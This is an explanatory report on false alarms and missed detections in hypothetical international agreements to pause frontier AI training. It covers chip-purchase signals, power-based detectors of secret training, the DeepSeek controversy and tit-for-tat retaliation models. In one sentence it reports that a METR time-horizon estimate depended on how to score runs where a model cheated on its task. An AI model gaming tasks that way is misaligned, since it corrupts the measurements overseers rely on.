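# False alarms and forgiveness in agreements to restrain AI development

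## What is a false alarm in an AI restraint agreement?

A restraint agreement is an agreement between states to limit or pause some kind of AI development. Its members would watch each other for cheating, using imperfect sources such as satellite photographs, chip counts, customs records and informants. A false alarm occurs when a state reads this evidence as a violation although the other side has complied. The opposite error, a missed detection, occurs when a real violation goes unnoticed. Both errors matter because such agreements rely on the threat of retaliation. That threat will deter little if most violations go unnoticed, and frequent false alarms will lead states to retaliate against partners that have complied.

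Suppose two states have paused frontier training, the training of AI models more capable than today's best. Eight months later, one learns that the other has received a very large order of AI chips. The chips might be for a secret training run, for serving existing models to customers, or for safety research. The hardware alone doesn't settle which, because all three uses draw on the same chips, as the economist Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In Gan's model of a pause between the United States and China, installed computing power doubles every six months even while both countries comply in full, so a large delivery is roughly what one should expect from a compliant partner.

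Whether the purchase matters depends on the agreement's terms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an upper limit on the computing power used to train an AI. Buying chips doesn't violate such a limit, though using them can. The watching state sees the delivery but not the use, and has to decide how to respond. There are four possible outcomes.

| | The watching state sees no violation | The watching state sees a violation |
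|---|---|---|
| **The other side complied** | Correct: restraint continues | False alarm (probability α per review) |
| **The other side cheated** | Missed detection (probability β per review) | Correct: the violation comes to light (probability 1 − β) |

A review here means one round of the relationship, in which each side acts, looks at the evidence and decides how to respond. The two error rates have different denominators because α is the chance of an alarm given that the other side complied, while β is the chance of no alarm given that it cheated. Neither rate is the chance that a particular accusation is wrong.

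Writing on AI verification tends to focus on catching cheats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, "typically by detecting violations". But detection alone can't provide that confidence. A monitoring system that raised an alarm at every chip delivery might catch every cheat who bought chips, yet the watching state would learn almost nothing from its alarms.

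A false alarm is also an honest mistake. If a government wants to leave the agreement and accuses a partner it knows to be innocent, the accusation is a pretext, and better instruments won't prevent it. The definition assumes that both sides agree on what the terms forbid. If they don't, they can sincerely disagree about whether a violation happened, and photographs won't settle the disagreement.

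False alarms in an AI restraint agreement are still hypothetical, because no international agreement to restrain frontier AI appears to be in force as of late November 2026. There are proposals, such as the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" for a verified US-China pause and the draft scheme in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China have also opened a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "superintelligence". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two sides to exchange practices for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and they have agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither measure limits development. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that they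 had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contained that understanding, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, and Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders may meet again in December. At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a common framework for AI risk, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. For now, predictions of what would happen after a false alarm have to rely on game theory, laboratory experiments and the history of arms control, none of which fits AI exactly.

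### Why retaliation can support restraint

States have a reason to cheat. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), they may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. Game theorists model this as a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two arrested partners can each get a shorter sentence by testifying against the other, whatever the other does, yet both would serve less time if both kept quiet than if both testified.

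In this example, each side gains b = 3 at every review from the other's restraint and loses c = 1 from its own. If both race, both get 0. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it races. B can reason the same way. So both race and get 0, when both could have had 2.

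In Gan's similar account of AI, a country that holds back alone is exposed, both countries benefit if both hold back, and each still has an incentive to advance secretly. This account assumes what the national payoffs are, and the assumption could be wrong. A government convinced that its own racing would probably end in catastrophe would hold back no matter what its rival did, so it wouldn't be in a prisoner's dilemma and nobody would need to threaten it. The analysis of retaliation applies to governments that see the danger but are still tempted to race.

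Because a pause lasts through many reviews, each side can make its restraint at one review depend on what the other did at the last. Finke mentions sanctions, escalation to the UN Security Council, and a more ambitious arrangement in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. The simplest possible form of retaliation, and the one used for the numbers below, is for the wronged side to stop restraining itself too.

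Two rules for doing this come up constantly:

- **Tit-for-tat:** start by restraining, then copy what the other side appeared to do last time. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport entered this rule in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won both.
- **Grim trigger:** restrain until the first apparent violation, then never again.

The word "appeared" matters because a state can respond only to what the evidence suggests its partner did.

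Whether the threat is enough depends on how much each side cares about later reviews. The discount factor, δ, measures this as the value today of one unit of payoff at the next review. With δ = 0.95, a payoff of 2 at the next review is worth 1.9 now. Each side may discount later payoffs out of impatience and because there might be no next review, if a government falls or the technology makes the agreement pointless. If the chance of no next review were the only reason for discounting, δ = 0.95 would mean that the relationship lasts 20 reviews on average.

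Suppose for a moment that the evidence is perfect. Two states that restrain forever each get 2 at every review, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) today, or 40 when δ = 0.95. A state that cheats against grim trigger gets 3 once and 0 from then on. Restraint is the better choice when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

Tit-for-tat is much milder, but it gives the same condition. A state that cheats once and then returns to restraint gains 1 now. At the next review the other side retaliates, and the cheater gets −1 instead of 2, a loss of 3. Cheating once brings no net gain when 3δ ≥ 1, so δ must again be at least 1/3. In general the bound is c/b, where c is what a state gives up by restraining itself and b is what it gains from the other side's restraint. States with δ = 0.95 easily meet the condition under either rule.

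With perfect evidence, it hardly matters which rule the states adopt, because nobody cheats and the punishment is never used, however severe it is. When alarms can be false, states end up punishing partners who complied, and it then matters a great deal whether the punishment is losing one review or losing all of them.

A known end date can encourage cheating. If both sides know which review is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating at it. But then nothing that happens at the second-to-last review can affect the last one, so they may as well cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier review. In experiments, though, people often cooperate despite a known last round. Finke observes that developers who expected a fixed-term agreement to lapse could spend its final stretch preparing to surge ahead. He recommends a fixed period after which a new organization specifies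 the conditions under which development can safely go on. This should help, since the known date no longer has to be the last review.

### Kinds of mistake, and who sees the evidence

If the chip delivery was innocent, it leads to an error of perception, in which one side complied but the other believes that it did not. In an error of execution, a side meant to comply but broke the terms by accident, and can know that it did. For example, a government might order its companies to stay under a training limit, and one company might miscount its computing power and exceed it. If the rival notices, its alarm is not false, because the breach happened, although the rival may wrongly think it was deliberate.

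From the accuser's chair the two may look identical. They differ in what has been lost and in who knows what. After an error of execution the other side has really gone without its partner's restraint for a review, and gets −1 instead of 2. After an error of perception nobody has lost anything yet; the damage begins with the retaliation. A state that finds its own accident also knows why retaliation is coming. A state that complied has no reason to expect any. (The line blurs when a government doesn't know what its own companies are doing. It can then deny a real violation in perfect good faith.)

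Whether both sides see the evidence matters just as much. Under Plan A, as Gan summarizes it, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. If both governments receive the inspectors' findings, the evidence is public, meaning that each knows what the other has been told. An intercepted message or an informant's tip is private, because one side has it and the other may not know it exists.

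Suppose A gets a mistaken tip that B has broken the agreement, and resumes training for one quarter as punishment. If B knew about the tip, it could recognize the punishment, object, and wait for it to end. If B doesn't know about the tip, A seems to have broken the agreement for no reason, and B, which followed the rules, has what it considers an excellent case for retaliating. A single false alarm based on private evidence can therefore cause a true alarm on the other side, since A did stop restraining its development.

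States have reasons not to make evidence public, even though that is the obvious remedy. Showing a rival the intercept may mean losing the source. Opening data centers to inspectors may reveal more than compliance, and Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can itself threaten security. Gan's own model counts only the resources spent on monitoring and omits this security risk, so it probably understates the drawbacks of public evidence. Technology might reduce the conflict between transparency and security. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, sketch a scheme with special-purpose verification hardware in data centers, plus one mutually verified data center that can run privacy-preserving computations. In principle, both governments could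 then learn the answer to a question about compliance without either handing over the underlying data. They think that verifying rules on data-center AI is possible within a few years, given serious effort, but a feasible system can still have a high α.

### A worked example

It helps to have one set of numbers to carry through the argument.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Time between reviews | 3 months |
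| Gain per review from the other side's restraint, b | 3 |
| Cost per review of one's own restraint, c | 1 |
| Discount factor per review, δ | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate per review, α | 0.05 |
| Missed-detection rate per review, β | 0.20 |

These values are illustrative. Nobody has run an AI restraint agreement, so there are no measured error rates. The units of b and c are arbitrary, and mainly their ratio matters (one is three times the other).

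Even a small α can make a false alarm likely over several years. Suppose α is 0.05 and two states judge each other four times a year, which makes eight chances for a false alarm each year. If both comply throughout and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in the first year is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Over five years it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If both states follow grim trigger, this is also the probability that the agreement collapses within five years, even though neither side set out to break it.

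Repeated reviews make the β of 0.20 less worrying. A state that cheats at a single review has a one in five chance of escaping notice. If it cheats for a year, and each of the four reviews is an independent chance to catch it, the probability that it escapes notice every time is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600.

I would trust the second calculation less than the first.

Inspectors who miss a hidden site because they don't know where to look will probably miss it again next quarter, so a persistent cheat's chance of going undetected may be far higher than one in 600. False alarms can also cluster, since an ambiguous chip delivery may still look suspicious at the next review. Fixed values of b and c are a simplification too. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret advance later in the pause reaches the frontier sooner and leaves the other side less time to respond.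 An unnoticed violation in the third year would then be more dangerous than the same violation in the first.

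## Which signs of AI progress could be mistaken for cheating?

The false-alarm rate of 0.05 in the worked example was invented. A real rate would depend on which signs a state watches and how often a compliant partner produces them. The easiest signs to watch are mostly ones that any country with an AI industry produces all the time.

Harack and colleagues think that satellites and intelligence work can reveal another state's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power, but can't reliably reveal what the chips are computing. They judge that if an agreement took effect today, states could not verify compliance with rules on data-center computation. An early restraint agreement might therefore rely heavily on monitoring purchases, buildings and electricity use.

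### Large chip purchases

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to catch unauthorized training runs and data centers. One is to search customs records for unusual movements of GPUs, the chips most AI runs on. They write that a sudden surge in imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities need "would indicate non-compliance".

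Buying more chips than a company's declared needs would require may not be a sign of cheating. The declared needs might be out of date, because customer demand grew faster than forecast or because the company decided to replace its older chips early. Companies also stockpile. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly for fear that Washington would tighten its export controls, which it did two months later. A restraint agreement could set off the same rush if companies suspected that the next round of talks would cap purchases as well. The purchases would point to cheating if the chips were going to a training run above the limit, probably at an undeclared site.

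Suppose that, at a given review, a cheater would place such an order with probability 60% and a complier with probability 40%. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the other side cheated than if it complied:

0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the order carried no information, so 1.5 is very weak evidence. How much it should change a government's view also depends on how suspicious the government already was. A state that treated every such order as a violation would have an α of 0.40 and a β of 0.40. If two states judged each other this way four times a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first year would be 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98%.

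Better evidence must come from something a complier would rarely do or a cheater would rarely allow. Wasil and colleagues mention the US State Department's Blue Lantern program, which checks buyers of sensitive technology before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. A check after delivery could show whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to trying to find secret buildings. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras, or future chips could report their own location.

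Knowing where chips are still doesn't show what they are used for, but restricting how they are wired together can help. Chips that train one model together must exchange a lot of data, while a chip that answers text questions sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 could have fast links inside it and only a slow link to the outside, which would be enough for text but not for taking part efficiently in a large training run. If a buyer installed its new chips this way and let inspectors look at the cables, the innocent explanation would be much more believable.

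### New data centers and power demand

A large new building with heavy cooling equipment and its own substation may be a secret training site, but it may also be used to serve customers, run weather models or mine cryptocurrency. Wasil and colleagues would look for secret sites with satellite photographs, infrared images and electricity data, and they suggest estimating a site's computation from its energy use.

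A rough version of that conversion can estimate a site's capacity, which was never in doubt, but can't show how the site used it. A site that draws 100 megawatts could run about 70,000 chips, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of cooling. If each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the site achieves 40% of this in practice, it would need 41 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. (A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above that size.) At 20% it would need 83 days. Either way the site is big enough for a serious violation within one three-month review, but it could have used the same electricity to answer customers.

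Wasil and colleagues admit that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. But that comparison can also mislead, because electricity use lags behind growth when an economy moves from steel to services.

Several signs of the same purchase are only slightly stronger evidence of cheating than one. Suppose a chip order, a new building and a rise in power demand each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the ratios gives about 3.4, but this is valid only if the signs are independent once we know whether the state is cheating. These aren't, because anyone who buys 70,000 chips has to house and power them, whatever the chips are for. The combined ratio is still close to 1.5.

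An account of how the chips spent their time would separate the explanations. In Scher and Thiergart's version, the data center keeps a registry of its chips' work, and a verifier re-runs some of that work in a data center that both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. With the numbers above, 70,000 chips provide about 151 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million. An operator that can account for a little over 54% of its chip-hours has shown that such a run would not fit into the rest.

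Ruling out a secret training run gets harder as AI research advances. If better methods made a run of 10²⁵ operations as dangerous as a larger run is now, and the parties lowered the limit to match, the operator would have to account for more than 95% of its hours. Ordinary gaps in record-keeping could then look like room for a secret run. Harack and colleagues also assume that distributed training, in which several data centers work on one model, will lose little efficiency. Inspectors would therefore have to watch small sites too, and each extra site would be another chance for a false alarm.

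### Sudden jumps in capability

If a state tests its rival's latest model and finds it much better than expected, the cause could be a secret training run above the limit. It could also be a better training method, a model that the developer finished before the agreement began and released afterwards, or more computation spent on each answer. Whether these other causes are allowed depends on the agreement's terms. Finke's limit on training compute would allow better methods, while the draft scheme in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict dangerous research too.

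Large jumps in test scores are also quite normal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. This jump didn't violate any agreement, because none existed. But these developers were racing, so the same jump during a pause would deserve more suspicion.

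Part of a jump in scores may come from a change in how the model is tested. On the day that ARC Prize published the 62.7%, it also published a score of 99.9% for the same model. It used a different harness, the software that presents the puzzles to a model and carries out its moves, for each score. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, and the higher one came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. A government that compared last year's score from the standard harness with this year's score from the other could see a jump of 37 points even if the model hadn't changed.

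In June 2026, the research organization METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated on the task. An analyst who wanted to find a suspicious jump in capability, or to explain one away, could do so by choosing among these figures.

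Even a perfect measurement of capability would reveal little about the compute behind it, since developers keep learning to do more with less. Estimates of how fast vary a lot:

- Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year.
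- Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated a halving every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is 2.8 times a year, or anything from 1.8 to 5.3.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025).

Over two years these figures compound to a gain of between 3 and 28 times. Suppose an agreement capped training runs at 10²⁵ operations. After two years, a developer that never exceeded the cap might have a model that would have taken between 3 × 10²⁵ and 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train when the agreement began. A monitoring state that expected the slow rate would mistake the fast one for a large violation. Progress might well slow during a pause, because researchers need compute for their experiments, but nobody has measured by how much. The uncertainty can also hide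 cheating, if a secret run produces only the gains that optimists expected from better methods.

To tell whether a model improved because of a better method or a larger training run, a government would want to repeat the test with the same harness and scoring, then examine how the model was trained. Training records, chip-hour accounts and staff interviews would give direct evidence.

### The DeepSeek case

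Something like this happened in early 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its V3 model in December 2024. Its technical report put the final training run at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls. In January DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. On January 27 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value.

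No agreement limited DeepSeek's training, but US export controls did limit which chips it could buy, and observers disagreed about how to explain the surprise. Many believed the report and credited clever engineering. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that as he understood it DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, chips that Nvidia could not legally sell to China. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. Amodei thought that V3 was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. Neither he nor OpenAI was neutral, since he was arguing for stricter export controls and OpenAI was a competitor.

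The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips, but it counted Nvidia's whole Hopper family, which includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China at the time. Depending on the mix, 50,000 chips could mean large-scale smuggling or mostly legal purchases.

Outsiders could check part of DeepSeek's account. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, where a token is a short piece of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek also reported using 2.664 million chip-hours for this main stage of training. That works out to around 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, about a third of an H800's rated speed at a common precision. The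 claim is therefore physically plausible but not proven, since the token count and the chip-hours both came from DeepSeek.

DeepSeek disclosed more in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. The company said that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s, and acknowledged that it also owned older A100 chips, which it had used in preparatory work. It denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, although V3's training data included web pages that may have contained some. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, told Nature that he couldn't be completely sure R1 hadn't been trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the method was good enough to work without them.

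The reviewers had read a paper, though, and had not inspected a cluster. People still disputed how many chips DeepSeek had and whether any had been smuggled. In June 2025 a senior US official had told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The Nature paper appeared eight months after R1's release. By then, two governments with quarterly reviews would already have had to decide twice how to respond.

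### Alarms from technical checks

If the watched state lets monitoring instruments in, they can provide much more direct evidence of what it is doing. Researchers have recently published error rates for several such instruments, most of which are designed to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model).

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and fitted a classifier to labeled examples of training, inference and other work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one GPU and correctly classified 97% of 930 five-second recordings, using AI models that were new to the classifier. That accuracy can't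 be read as a false-alarm rate, because more than half of the recordings were of training and a real data center could have a completely different mix of work.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that uses the power draw of the whole facility. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, which creates a regular pulse in the power draw, and the method tracks this pulse as its rate changes. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which the operator declares its permitted work and the verifier records the GPU's current during that work. Any sufficiently different pattern in the current then triggers an alarm.

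Other checks repeat a sample of the computation. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) re-runs short segments of a training run from saved checkpoints. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) recomputes a model's outputs to check that an operator ran the model it claimed to run. These methods are meant for scientists and for customers of AI companies, but a treaty verifier could use similar ones to test an operator's registry.

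| Check | Test | Honest work flagged | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 3.06% | 98.9% of training |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility power, five-minute windows | 1% (set in advance) | At least 96% of undisguised training |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of current from one GPU, five-second windows | 0.6% when generating text, 0.1% when idle | At least 99.9% of training windows |
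| Nguyen and colleagues | 2,700 training runs of very small models | 0–4.4% of runs | Depends on the number of segments re-run |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Outputs of open models on two GPU types | 1% (set in advance) | Heavy compression of the model, almost always, within 300 tokens |

These are far better evidence than a chip order. Rahman and Tajdari's rates give a likelihood ratio of 0.989/0.0306, or about 32, compared with 1.5 for the order. But almost all of the rates apply to a few seconds or minutes of work, or to a single run, while α applies to a whole three-month review. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only after three of five consecutive windows look wrong, and it still raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a single GPU would produce about 250 false alarms per review. The rate is uncertain because it is based on one event, and nearly all of those hours were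 idle time. Kimpson recorded no alarms in the half hour of actual text generation, but a test that short is consistent with a true rate of up to about six an hour.

Statistical methods can limit the total number of false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues compare each five-minute window with 5,000 simulated innocent windows and calculate p, roughly the share that score at least as high. They convert p into a factor, e = 1/(2√p), multiply the factors of successive windows, and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An ordinary window usually shrinks the product, but two windows that both outscored every innocent example would have factors of about 35 each, enough together to raise an alarm. If the windows are independent, the probability of a false alarm stays below 0.1% however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, there were three false alarms. Across 100 facilities,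 a rate of 0.1% per review would still mean a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm, almost twice the α of the worked example.

The independence matters a great deal. Suppose an innocent job has a slight pulse of its own that gives p = 0.05 in every window. Each factor is about 2.24, so the product passes 1,000 after nine windows, or 45 minutes, and longer monitoring only increases confidence in the mistaken accusation.

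Kimpson and colleagues give examples of such jobs, including requests that arrive at regular intervals, servers that only read users' prompts, and large batches of model evaluations, which a developer under a safety agreement might run often. Even a GPU's own power management can produce a slow ripple. A verifier could keep a list of each facility's known innocent rhythms, as astronomers do when they search for gravitational waves, but it would need access to the hardware to compile one. These detection rates all come from a model of a data center, and nobody has yet tried the method on power data from a real one.

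Honest mistakes by the inspectors can have the same effect. In one of Kimpson's tests, the verifier's reference contained only text generation, although the operator had also declared idle time. The monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. When Kimpson took the reference from a few minutes of a single day's work, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Classifiers can also fail in a new setting. Kimpson applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to a GPU processing prompts, and one labeled 2.4% of the windows as training while the other labeled all of them as training.

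An honest computation can give a different result when a verifier re-runs it, because chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers varies with the workload. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers. If both sides use the same random seed, more than 98% of tokens match, and the verifier can judge the remaining differences over many tokens. The verifier then has to decide how much difference to tolerate, and a tolerance wide enough to accept more honest hardware will also miss more small deviations. When Karvonen and colleagues widened the tolerance to accept two types of GPU, one of their models became hard to distinguish from the same model with a slightly altered setting.

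Nguyen and colleagues state this trade-off explicitly for training, where a stricter check catches more cheats but also rejects more honest work. If a fraction s of a run's segments is made up and the verifier re-runs k segments at random, the probability of hitting at least one made-up segment is at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With s = 0.2 and k = 10, this bound is 89%. But each extra segment also gives an honest result another chance to fall outside the tolerance. Estimating the tolerance from too few re-runs adds to this risk, as *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) reports. Three re-runs provide only three distances from which to judge the normal spread, while five provide ten, and a tolerance based on three can be tight enough to reject an honest party. The experiment had only 15 honest trials, too few to show how often this happens.

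Some alarms will be correct and still not mean cheating. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A check on the outputs should flag an operator with a bug like that, because the operator isn't running the model as declared. In a restraint agreement, this would be an error of execution.

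Kimpson proposes treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly. An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, and the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. An investigator might find an unintended error or a necessary change of plan. The absence of an alarm needs checking too, so Kimpson would regularly test the monitor on work that the verifier knows to be training.

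Someone still has to choose the detector's sensitivity. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false positives, and a cloud provider to prefer a higher threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers. A state in a restraint agreement is concerned about both missing secret training and flagging legitimate work.

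## How can one false alarm undo a tit-for-tat agreement?

Every check described so far will sometimes flag honest work. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the two states respond. If both follow tit-for-tat, each copying what the other appeared to do last time, the harm can continue long after the mistake.

### The echo of retaliation

Suppose both states in the worked example have been complying, and state A mistakes an innocent chip delivery for a sign of secret training at review 1. Neither state makes any other error.

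| Review | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) | Who sees a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | restrains | restrains | 2, 2 | A, wrongly |
| 2 | races | restrains | 3, −1 | B, correctly |
| 3 | restrains | races | −1, 3 | A, correctly |
| 4 | races | restrains | 3, −1 | B, correctly |

At review 2, A races to punish a violation that never happened. B sees this and punishes A at review 3. By then A has gone back to restraint, because it saw B restrain at review 2. B's punishment therefore looks to A like a new violation, and A retaliates at review 4. The retaliation never dies out by itself, because each punishment prompts another.

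Each state now averages 1 per review instead of 2. From review 2 onward, the echo is worth about 21 to A and 19 to B, compared with 40 each for unbroken restraint. A does slightly better because it races first. One misread delivery has roughly halved the agreement's value to both states, although neither wanted to cheat. An error of execution, in which B broke the terms by accident at review 1, would have had the same effect from review 2 onward.

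A second error can end the echo or make it worse. At each review, one state is racing and the other is restraining. If the restraining state fails to notice the race, it has nothing to punish, and both restrain at the next review. If instead the racing state mistakes its partner's restraint for a violation, it races again just as its partner retaliates. Both are then racing, and each has a real violation to punish, so mutual retaliation continues until at least one of them misses something. (If both errors happen at once, they cancel out, and the same state simply races twice in a row.)

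With α = 0.05 and β = 0.20, the echo has a 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% chance per review of ending in mutual restraint and a 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% chance of turning into mutual retaliation. It therefore lasts a little over four reviews on average, or about 13 months, and ends in mutual restraint about five times in six.

### How often each side restrains in the long run

These transitions are easier to follow as two separate chains of replies. Apart from errors, A's action at review 1 determines B's at review 2, which determines A's at review 3. B's action at review 1 starts the other chain. The chains never affect each other, because each state responds only to its partner's last action.

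At any moment, a chain carries either restraint or retaliation. A false alarm switches it from restraint to retaliation, with probability α per review. A missed detection switches it back, with probability β. In the worked example, a chain alternates between periods of restraint averaging 1/0.05 = 20 reviews and periods of retaliation averaging 1/0.20 = 5, so it carries restraint 20/25 = 80% of the time.

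The general formula takes two lines of algebra. Let p be the long-run share of reviews in which a given state restrains. It restrains if its partner restrained and there was no false alarm, or if its partner raced and it didn't notice:

p = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β.

Solving for p gives

**p = β / (α + β).**

*A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) gives a more general formula for players who respond only to their partner's last move. If x is the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated and y is the chance after the partner defected, two such players each cooperate in a share y/(1 − x + y) of rounds. Tit-for-tat with imperfect evidence has x = 1 − α and y = β, which gives the same p. The paper is about evolving populations. This report adds the interpretation of x and y as error rates in an arms agreement, the two-chain argument, and the figures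 for the worked example.

The value of p depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. If two states bought better instruments and halved both α and β, the long-run share would stay at 80%. If α and β are equal, the share is one half, however small they are. Each of the four combinations of restraining and racing then occurs a quarter of the time, so each state averages (2 − 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1 per review, which is no better than in a permanent echo.

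Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". With no errors at all, tit-for-tat keeps two players cooperating forever, but the rarer errors are, the longer they take to correct. If false alarms and missed detections are equally rare, and both very rare, an agreement seldom goes wrong, but when it does, it stays wrong for a very long time.

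Molander's result describes what happens after "a very long time", which an agreement with excellent instruments might never reach. If α and β were both 0.001, a chain would carry restraint for an average of 1,000 reviews before its first false alarm, or 250 years of quarterly reviews. After ten years, each state would still have about a 96% probability of restraining. The worked example approaches the long run quickly, with the probability that a given state restrains falling from 100% to 82% within two years.

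The 80% figure also overstates how well the agreement works. Because the two chains are independent, both states restrain at only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of reviews. Exactly one races at 32% of reviews, and both race at 4%. If the agreement is meant to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, 64% is the more relevant figure.

In this example nobody set out to cheat, and every real violation was a reply to an earlier alarm. In the long run, a state sees a false violation at 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of reviews and a real one at 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, so four out of five alarms are correct. An investigator who later checked the alarms one by one would find a lot of racing and could wrongly conclude that the agreement had failed because its members cheated.

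### Missed detections also weaken deterrence

In the formula, p describes two states that race only in retaliation, so a higher β leads to more restraint. This doesn't mean that states should want worse detectors, because if retaliation becomes too unlikely, a state will be tempted to race for its own gain.

Suppose a state cheats at one review and then returns to restraint. It gains c = 1 immediately. At the next review, its partner restrains with probability β, instead of 1 − α if the state had complied. The expected loss is therefore (1 − α − β) × b, multiplied by δ because it comes one review later. In the worked example this is 0.75 × 3 × 0.95, or about 2.1, which is more than the gain of 1, so cheating leaves the state worse off.

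| α | β | Each side restrains | Both restrain | Expected loss from cheating once (gain: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 80% | 64% | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 25% | 2.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% | 25% | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 93% | 87% | 0.7 |

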